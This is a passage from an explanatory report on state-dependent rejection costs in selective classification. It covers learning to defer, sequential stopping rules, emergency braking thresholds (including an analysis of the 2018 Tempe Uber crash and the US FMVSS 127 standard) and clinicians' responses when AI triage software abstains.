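Weighting errors by their severity is not enough when the rejection cost also varies. A classifier that does this rejects when $e(x,s)\,C_e(s)$ exceeds a fixed number, which is right only if the rejection cost is the same in every state. Suppose the fixed number is 0.1 and both costs double in some state, with the error cost rising from 1 to 2. The classifier then rejects above an error probability of 0.05, although the right threshold is still 0.1. As a result, it withholds more answers in a state where withholding them is more harmful.

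Setting a separate coverage target for each state can reproduce the right thresholds. But the designer has to know the cost ratios to choose the targets, and a target chosen on past data will give the wrong threshold if the inputs within a state become harder or easier.

Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021), in *RISAN*, criticise training to a coverage target because it fixes the share of rejections in advance, so the network rejects inputs even when it could separate the classes easily. Zwart uses a different quantity, also called coverage, which is how often the set of labels a classifier outputs contains the true one. Zwart finds that two settings of the same classifier can have the same coverage in this sense but be optimal for different costs, sometimes with no cost at which both are optimal.

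### Training for changing costs

The simplest way to use a varying cost is to compute the threshold each time the model runs, so that a change in costs requires no retraining. But the model's confidence then has to be accurate over the whole range of thresholds that may be used, and within each state. If only 5 percent of the cases used for calibration are urgent, a model could be badly underconfident on them and still look well calibrated overall.

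A model trained for one preset cost can avoid estimating probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train a yes-or-no classifier for each class to decide whether that class's probability exceeds $1 - c$. The training loss contains $c$, so a new cost requires a new set of classifiers. Training one set per cost could be practical for a machine with two or three distinct states, but not for a cost that changes continuously.

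Another approach is to learn the decision to abstain from data. In the method of Mao and colleagues, a predictor $h$ chooses the class and a separate rejector $r$ abstains when its output is zero or negative. The loss on an example is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + c(x)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes a smoother substitute for this loss, because minimizing it directly is usually intractable. The designer can train both parts together, or train the rejector afterwards for a predictor that already exists, which matters when the predictor took days to train. One argument for a rejector is that confidence thresholds can be suboptimal when the predictor is not the best possible one.

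Learning both parts together can fail early in training. Cheng and colleagues point out that if a model's prediction errors are far above the rejection cost, rejecting everything gives the lowest training loss.

If the cost depends on the operating state, the rejector needs the state, or the cost itself, as an input. A rejector that receives only $x$ can do no better than compare $e(x)$ with the average cost of rejecting inputs that look like $x$. When urgent and ordinary inputs look alike, that average is the 0.115 from the example, and a more powerful network would learn the same number. The training data must also cover the range of costs the system will encounter. One way to do this is to draw a cost at random for each training example, give it to the rejector, and use the same cost in the loss.

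A rejection rule can vary with the input even when the rejection cost is constant. RISAN, the network of Kalra and colleagues, learns a rejection band whose width differs for each input. The rejection cost, which its designers describe as an input to the network, is a single number $d$ in the training loss. The band adapts to how the network scores different inputs at that cost, and changing $d$ would require retraining the network.

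### When an expert takes the case

If a person or a second model decides the withheld cases, the rejection cost is the chance that this expert is wrong, plus any fee for asking. Training a system to compare this cost with the model's own chance of error is called learning to defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) gives the rule for any number of experts. Each expert's cost on a case is its loss plus its fee, and the best system sends the case to the expert with the lowest expected cost. With one expert who is wrong with probability $h(x,s)$ and has a fee of $\beta$, the model should keep the case when its confidence exceeds $1 - h(x,s) - \beta$.

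The expert's overall error rate is a poor substitute for $h(x,s)$, because experts tend to struggle with the same cases as models. Suppose the expert is wrong on 10 percent of the cases that the model gets right and on 60 percent of those that it gets wrong. (These rates come from an illustration by Montreuil and colleagues.) If they hold for every kind of input, then on a case where the model's error probability is $e$, the expert's is

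$$0.1(1-e) + 0.6e = 0.1 + 0.5e.$$

The rejection cost rises with the difficulty of the case. Without a fee, deferring is worthwhile only when $e$ exceeds 0.2, and with a fee of 0.02, only when it exceeds 0.24. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of all cases, the expert is wrong on 15 percent. A designer who used 0.15 as a constant cost would defer cases with $e = 0.18$ to the expert, who is wrong on 19 percent of them.

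To learn these rates, the system needs past cases with both the true class and the expert's answer. These cases should come from the states in which the system will defer, since records from a quiet shift may be a poor guide to how the same person performs on a busy one.

The expert's error also depends on the information that comes with the case. Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose a source of advice, such as retrieved documents, to send to the expert. Adding a source is worthwhile exactly when it is expected to reduce that expert's loss by more than the source's cost. An expert who does worse than others without advice may therefore become the best choice with the right source.

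They also show that a plausible way of training such a system can lead it to choose the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with advice from an expensive source, and the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But if the training loss multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of advice, the 0.90 counts against the first expert even though the system would never use the expensive source. In one version, the comparison is between $2\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} = 0.60$ and $2\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.20} = 0.40$ instead of between 0.10 and 0.20, so the system chooses the second expert.

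### Waiting for another observation

When the fallback is to wait, the rejection cost depends on what the classifier will do later, including whether it will wait again. The decision is therefore a stopping problem, in which the classifier chooses at each moment whether to answer or keep observing. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) notes that histories of the subject often start with Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests.

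Suppose at most $n$ further observations can arrive before the deadline. Let $p$ be the current probability of each class, $e(p)$ the error probability of the best answer, and $k_n$ the expected harm from waiting for the next observation. The lowest achievable loss is

$$V_n(p) = \min\{\,e(p),\; k_n + \mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(p')]\,\}, \qquad V_0(p) = e(p),$$

where $p'$ is the probability after the next observation. The second term in the braces is the rejection cost. Chow's rule applies at every step, but the designer has to calculate the costs backwards from the deadline.

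Suppose the two kinds of error are equally costly and each observation independently points to the right class 80 percent of the time. With one observation left and confidence above 0.80, even a contrary result would not change the answer, so waiting is pointless. Below 0.80, the final answer will follow the new observation and be wrong 20 percent of the time, so the rejection cost is $0.20 + k_1$, where $k_1$ is the cost of waiting. If $k_1$ is 0.02, the classifier should answer once its confidence reaches 0.78. If $k_1$ is 0.30 or more, it should answer at once, even when its confidence is only 0.5.

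With two observations left, waiting can pay at confidences above 0.80, because two contrary results together might change the answer. These are the thresholds when both waits cost 0.02, and when the second one costs 0.10 because the deadline is near:

| Observations left | Threshold, both waits cost 0.02 | Threshold, last wait costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0 | Always answer | Always answer |

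The threshold falls as time runs out, even when every wait has the same cost, because there is less left to learn. A rising cost lowers the threshold further, even before the increase takes effect.

The same pattern holds more generally. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) studies decisions whose deadline is uncertain. For a large class of deadline distributions, the best rule requires steadily less evidence as time passes. Frazier and Yu contrast this with the usual models in neuroscience, which have a fixed threshold because they have no deadline. In *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017), a system tests a resource to decide whether to use or discard it, and the two thresholds move closer together as the deadline approaches.

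A deadline alone is not a reason to answer early, though. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a statistical test whose reward for detecting an effect is the same at any time up to a fixed deadline. In one standard case, testing the mean of normally distributed data, the best test never announces a result before the deadline. Similarly, if waiting were free in the example above, the classifier would wait for every observation that could still change its answer. To get earlier answers, the designer has to count the harm that builds up during the wait.

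*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) proves that a higher cost of delay never makes it better to wait longer. Raising the cost of delay never makes a plan that involves waiting less costly, and it doesn't change the cost of stopping now. So if waiting is worthwhile at the higher cost of delay, it is also worthwhile at the lower one.

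The cost of delay can greatly change when a monitor should sound an alarm. In Liang's numerical example, a monitor watches for a hidden change that begins at a random time, after 20 time units on average. A false alarm costs 1, and each unit of delay after the change costs $c$. Staying silent corresponds to abstaining. The monitor should sound the alarm when the probability that the change has begun reaches 0.17 if $c = 0.5$, or 0.01 if $c = 5$. The lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. If the harm accelerates with time, the monitor also needs to estimate how long ago the change began, as well as its probability.

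*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, a medical program that decides how long to keep refining a probability before recommending a treatment. Protos uses the delay for more computation rather than new observations, but the trade-off is the same. It measures the cost of delay as an added risk of death per second, and can adjust that figure for the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. In a case of possible severe respiratory failure, Protos stopped after 20 seconds because further computation was no longer worth the delay. With a lower cost of delay, it continued for 40 seconds, until no remaining uncertainty could change its recommendation. It advised against the invasive treatment both times.

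## Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too lightly or not at all. If the system withholds braking, the car usually continues at the same speed and crashes. If the car brakes hard for something harmless, the car behind may hit it. The cost of each mistake depends on speed, distance and following traffic, all of which can change within a second.

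Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated both mistakes. With normal perception, their car never hit the vehicle it was following on a highway. When that vehicle vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. When a nonexistent obstacle appeared, the car made an emergency stop in 41.8 percent of runs. In 38.7 percent of the runs with false braking, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds of travel. The shorter gap increases the risk of a rear-end collision, but the simulation does not show how often one would occur.

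### The cost of waiting a tenth of a second

A car travelling at speed $v$ with a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s (45 mph) and 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. At half the speed it is only 6.25 metres.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its brakes take full effect at once. It covers 2 metres in each tenth of a second that it waits:

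| Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed | Share of the original energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 29 m | 0 | 0 |
| 27 m | 0 | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 | 0 |
| 23 m | 5.7 m/s | 8% |
| 21 m | 8.0 m/s | 16% |
| 19 m | 9.8 m/s | 24% |

As long as the obstacle is more than 25 metres away, waiting uses up some of the margin but does not cause a collision. Once the margin is gone, waiting another tenth of a second raises the impact speed from 0 to 5.7 m/s. A car that starts braking $\tau$ seconds too late hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2av\tau}$. The impact speed therefore rises fastest at the start of the delay, while the impact energy rises by the same amount with every tenth of a second. By either measure, the cost of withholding braking is close to zero when the obstacle is more than 25 metres away and large when it is closer.

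Many systems decide when to brake from the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. To stop for a stationary obstacle, a car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ must brake at least $v/2a$ seconds before impact, so faster cars must brake earlier. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking 1.2 seconds before impact is enough at speeds of up to 19.2 m/s, but a car at 30 m/s must brake 1.9 seconds before impact. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a proposal from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, reports that carmakers' systems begin braking no more than 2 seconds before impact in order to avoid false activations.

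### How likely a collision must be

Optimal-alarm theory studies when to give warning of an event that may or may not happen, such as a bankruptcy or the failure of a machine part. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, apply it to cars. Let a missed collision cost $R_{FN}$ and a false alarm $R_{FP}$, with correct decisions costing nothing. The system should raise the alarm when the probability of a collision exceeds

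$$\frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FN} + R_{FP}}.$$

The same comparison determined when the press should stop. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability of a collision is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

For braking, $R_{FN}$ should include only the harm that the system can still prevent. Suppose it makes a new decision every tenth of a second. The cost of withholding braking once is then the extra harm from starting a tenth of a second later. Here are some imagined costs, assuming the system decides correctly at the next opportunity:

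| State | Extra harm from withholding, if the hazard is real | Harm from braking, if it is not | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample braking margin, no car behind | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Margin gone, no car behind | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Margin gone, car close behind | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Same, at twice the speed | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

In a real system, these figures would have to come from a hazard analysis. The threshold drops sharply when the margin runs out, because the car no longer has time to wait for better evidence. A car close behind raises the threshold again. Doubling the speed doubles the impact energy added by each tenth of a second of delay, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that false activations also become much more dangerous at high speed. The last row is based on the assumption that they become four times as harmful. If they became only twice as harmful, the threshold would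 stay at 0.33.

A low threshold also requires an accurate estimate of the collision probability. If the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, Motro and colleagues show that the error adds at most $\epsilon(R_{FN} + R_{FP})$ to the expected loss. When a missed collision costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, an error of 0.02 adds at most 0.22. If the cost of a missed collision rises to 100, the same error could add about 2. That is more than the cost of a false alarm, so braking every time would be better than relying on the estimate. A system can estimate the probability by simulating many possible movements of the vehicles and counting how many end in a collision. By the bound that Motro and colleagues use, about 23,000 simulations are enough to keep the error below 0.02 with 98 percent confidence. The system needs more simulations as the cost of a missed collision increases.

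### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

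The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the class changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It also treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. As a result, it kept predicting that she would remain still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

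The system classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had classified her as a bicycle directly in its path and could no longer steer around her. It now recognized an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the system did not brake for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

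The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked only after it hit the pedestrian.

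Action suppression was a fixed one-second delay, not a confidence threshold, so it would have lasted just as long however sure the system was of the hazard. The crash is therefore not an example of Chow's rule with a badly chosen rejection cost, but it does show how dangerous withholding an action can be. By Uber's definition, an emergency began only when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its normal braking limits, so the delay came when waiting was most harmful.

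The misclassification had taken up more than four seconds by then. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. Other factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The NTSB also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous.

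### How much the one-second delay mattered

The following idealised calculation is not the NTSB's. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Had it immediately reached a deceleration of 7 m/s², its impact speed would have been

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}.$$

But under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, its deceleration could only build up gradually and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds and hit the pedestrian at about 15.6 m/s. These are the main cases:

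| Braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None before impact, as recorded | 17.4 m/s |
| At once, under the jerk limit | 15.6 m/s |
| At once, with 7 m/s² immediately | 8.0 m/s |
| After the one-second delay, with 7 m/s² immediately | 16.7 m/s |

Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by less than 2 m/s. Removing the jerk limit alone would have lowered it even less, because almost no distance was left after the delay. Removing both would have cut the impact energy by nearly four fifths. The cost of withholding braking therefore depends on how hard the car can brake once the system acts.

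The car also had a braking system made by Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. Uber later made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own system to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could not prevent a crash.

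### Missed and false activations in the US standard

In 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking. It applies to new passenger cars and other light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

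The rule as amended that November (Federal Register, 2024) requires emergency braking to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests.

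Allowing only one run makes the standard much stricter on missed activations. Suppose a car avoids contact 95 percent of the time in each of ten test scenarios. It has about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten with one run each, but would have a 96 percent chance if it needed only five successes in seven runs of each.

The standard requires the car to pass two tests for false activations. These can catch a system that brakes in a known, harmless situation, but they cannot measure how often it brakes falsely on ordinary roads. A system that brakes for one harmless object in a thousand would almost certainly pass both. The standard's tests therefore put more pressure on manufacturers to avoid misses than false activations, though manufacturers still have to consider recalls, complaints and lawsuits over needless braking.

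The standard does not set a confidence threshold or a ratio between the two costs. It requires the car to warn the driver when a malfunction or a blocked sensor leaves the braking system unable to meet the requirements. An uncertain detection by a working system is not a malfunction, so the driver may get no warning when the system withholds braking. The standard also bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch emergency braking off, so drivers cannot use one to avoid false activations.

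The standard has been adopted, but manufacturers do not yet have to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as done. According to the agency, preliminary tests show that 2025 models have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

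Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, reports that manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. However, that pledge covered only low-speed braking, and most deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how well the systems must work at higher speeds, where the car needs to brake earlier and a false activation does more harm.

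### Missed and false braking in a simulated monitor

A study from November 2026 gives rates for both mistakes. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a backup system for an automated car. It has its own laser scanner and can apply the brakes, but it cannot steer. From the planned path, it works out the corridor that the car's body will pass through, and looks for objects there. The stretch in which an object can trigger immediate braking has a length of

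$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + b,$$

where $\tau$ is the system's delay and $b$ is a safety buffer.

The monitor uses two kinds of evidence. The first is an object's position, which may show that it is blocking the corridor within this distance. The second is a prediction of whether the object will still be there when the car arrives, which the monitor can make once it has a reliable estimate of the object's motion. Either kind can trigger braking alone, and weaker evidence of both kinds can trigger it together. To avoid reacting to noise, the monitor normally waits for two or three consecutive scans, taken a tenth of a second apart, to agree.

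Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters in each of two scenarios, at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h. In one, a vehicle ahead braked. In the other, a pedestrian-sized object crossed the car's path.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Object crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Missed | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.20%) |
| Encounters with no collision, even without braking | 18 | 71,497 |
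| Braked falsely | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.12%) |

The 22 percent false-braking rate behind a vehicle comes from only 18 encounters, a much smaller sample than for the crossing figures. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent, so this rate does not show that the monitor brakes falsely more often behind a vehicle than at a crossing.

Most crossing objects are visible for several scans. After three scans, the monitor no longer brakes based on position alone and relies on predicted motion instead. A narrow object then appears urgent only when it is already close. When the monitor did command braking, it did so an average of 0.35 seconds before the collision would have happened.

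Pan and colleagues deliberately accept these misses to keep false alarms low. They expect the main driving system to handle crossings that it can observe in time. If it caught 99 percent of the 8,387 missed collisions, 84 would remain. But the monitor is meant for sudden hazards that the main system cannot process in time, so the main system is the least reliable fallback for those hazards. A catch rate averaged over all crossings could therefore understate the cost of withholding braking when the monitor is needed most.

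The simulation also contains far more collisions than ordinary traffic. In the simulation, 97 percent of the monitor's braking commands at crossings were for real collisions. If only one crossing in a thousand would lead to an avoidable collision and the rest were harmless, the monitor would make about 15 false stops for every collision it responded to, assuming the same error rates. Whether that is acceptable would depend on how harmful a false stop is at these low speeds.

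Miss rates also don't measure whether a detection came in time. In another of their simulations, Pan and colleagues placed an obstacle at the edge of the car's path on bends. With a simpler, parallelogram-shaped monitoring area, the monitor detected the obstacle in every trial, but the car still hit it in 36.1 percent of them. The obstacle was often already within the stopping distance when it entered the area. The curved corridor prevented all of these collisions.

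### Braking gently while in doubt

A car can also brake gently while it collects more evidence, much as the press could slow to a crawl. Suppose the costs are:

| | Real hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 2 | 0.05 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 1 |

If the car can only brake hard or not brake at all, it should brake hard when the probability of a hazard exceeds 9 percent. If it can also brake gently, it should do so from about 0.6 percent and brake hard only above 32 percent. With the gentle option, the car responds to much weaker evidence of a hazard and makes fewer hard stops for harmless objects.

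Gentle braking also gives the system more time to decide. Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, now 45 metres from a possible obstacle. If it holds its speed for one second, it reaches the 25-metre mark and has to decide at once. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second, it is 26 metres away and travelling at 18 m/s, so it can stop in just over 20 metres. The remaining 5.75 metres give it about 0.3 seconds, enough for three more scans from a sensor like the one on Pan and colleagues' monitor.

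Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a preventive system on this principle. It would begin braking whenever the car was too close to stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked hard, even if no collision was yet imminent. It would increase the braking gradually, so that a false activation would neither jolt the driver nor surprise the one behind. They argue that manufacturers could then tune the system to miss fewer hazards and use it at higher speeds. They estimate that it would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, whereas existing systems prevent 64 percent of those involving injuries. The 99 percent figure comes from an assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 dangerous situations, not from road trials. Drivers could also turn the system off, and those who found the frequent mild braking annoying might do so.

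Adaptive cruise control, already available in commercial cars, keeps a set speed and brakes early and gradually for vehicles ahead. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) compared it with emergency braking on two cars approaching a stationary dummy vehicle on a test track. Cruise control often began with mild braking and braked hard only about a second before impact, while emergency braking went almost directly to hard braking. Cruise control stopped the car in nearly every standard test, with some failures above 80 km/h. Emergency braking succeeded in every standard test below 40 km/h but less consistently at higher speeds.

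The comparison does not isolate the effect of braking early, because cruise control was already controlling the car's speed, whereas a person was driving in the emergency-braking tests. Cellina and colleagues note that a car may suppress emergency braking after detecting steering, which can be a sign that the driver is paying attention. They also found that the driver's speed varied more in the failed tests, but that analysis included only five failures.

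Gentle braking has to begin early to be useful. In the table of costs, it reduces the harm of a real hazard from 10 to 2. If it only reduced the harm to 9.5, the two thresholds would meet at 9 percent, and gentle braking would never be the best choice. By the time Uber's system detected an emergency, gradual braking could do little. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away, and a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. To start braking then, the system would have had to treat its changing classifications as a sign of uncertainty. Instead, it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle travelling in the next lane and detected no hazard.

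## Triage and diagnosis, where a person takes the withheld case

When hospital software withholds an answer, a nurse or doctor normally takes the case, whereas a car usually keeps going when its braking system withholds one. The rejection cost in a hospital is therefore mainly the harm from the clinician's mistakes plus the harm done while the patient waits. Both vary from patient to patient, and the harm from mistakes can change simply because the clinician is told that the software abstained.

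### Under-triage and delay

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. More than 70 percent of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V for the least. Under-triage gives a patient too low a priority, so they wait behind people who are less ill. Over-triage gives a patient too high a priority and takes up staff and beds that others may need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* notes that long waits are associated with higher mortality, but that is an average over patients whose risks differ greatly.

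Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined three conditions in which time matters. They used the records of 5,929 patients at 21 emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. Of these, 4,534 had a severe type of heart attack, 915 had bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage) and 480 had a tear in the wall of the body's main artery (aortic dissection). An algorithm checked each triage decision afterwards against the care that the patient turned out to need, and classed 37 percent of the patients as under-triaged. These are the typical times from arrival, adjusted for age, vital signs, symptoms and other differences:

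| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Order for a head scan | 12.8 min | 15.2 min |
| | Order for blood pressure drugs | 85.0 min | 118.3 min |
| Aortic dissection | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 min | 46.1 min |
| | Order for beta blockers | 30.7 min | 48.3 min |
| | Leaving the emergency department | 295 min | 359 min |

Earlier studies cited by Sax and colleagues put the death rate from aortic tears near the heart at 0.5 to 2 percent for each hour after symptoms begin. At that rate, the extra 64 minutes before leaving the emergency department would mean roughly 0.5 to 2 more deaths per 100 patients. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every tear was near the heart and that definitive treatment would have removed the risk at once. Sax and colleagues measured delays, not deaths. Vague symptoms may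 also make patients both easier to under-triage and slower to diagnose, in which case triage did not cause the whole delay. Still, the same extra hour would do no lasting harm to a patient with a sprained wrist, so a single rejection cost cannot be right for every patient.

For heart attacks, the differences in time to the first tests were less than a minute. The hospitals had a protocol for triage nurses to arrange an electrocardiogram, which was typically ordered within five minutes whatever the triage level. A triage model that withheld its answer on such a patient would probably do little harm, because the patient would get the electrocardiogram anyway. A similar protocol would be harder to write for the other two conditions, because their symptoms are less consistent. About 79 percent of heart attack patients came in with chest pain, compared with only 48 percent of those with a dissection,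 and only 46 percent of those with bleeding around the brain came in with a headache.

The study also shows that the people who take withheld cases make mistakes. Nurses had assigned all of these triage levels, and more than a third were too low.

### What clinicians do when the software abstains

Developers often estimate the effect of abstention without testing it in practice. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions and a model's predictions on the same past cases, then use the clinician's decision wherever the model would have abstained. This estimate is reliable only if clinicians who know the model has abstained decide as they would unaided.

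Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient may have any combination of the three, or none, so every case involved three separate decisions about whether to treat. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the causes.

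Everyone did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions, each a score from 0 to 100 for one cause. The remaining 134 saw the same predictions, but with "the model defers to you" in place of the withheld scores. Before seeing these cases, they had to confirm that the message meant the patient might or might not have the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

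The model made 135 predictions on 45 patients. The researchers selected 28 to withhold by checking the predictions against the known diagnoses. They included three correct predictions (about 11 percent of the 28) because a real system would also withhold some good answers. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, of which 91 percent were right.

These are the results for treatment decisions on the 28 selected predictions:

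| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI. Withholding the advice narrowed the gap to 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians told that the AI had abstained gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed needed treatments significantly more often.

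One possible reason is that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Another is that the causes with a visible score came to mind more easily than the cause without one. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience with the software might help, but the study was too small to test the difference, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

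### How strong the evidence is

The result for missed treatments needs to be replicated, because Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting the data. Withholding the predictions restored accuracy to 62 percent, close to the 63 percent measured without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

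The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from the later ones. Only the comparison between the two AI groups was randomized. In that comparison, withholding bad advice still looks better than showing it, because clinicians who did not see the mostly wrong predictions gave fewer unneeded treatments (41 versus 55 percent) and missed needed ones about as often (42 versus 41 percent).

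Withholding some predictions also looks better over all 135 predictions. On the 107 that both groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76 percent without AI, 81 percent for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83 percent for those who had some withheld. Averaging these results with those for the other 28, weighted by the number of predictions, gives overall accuracies of about 73, 75 and 77 percent.

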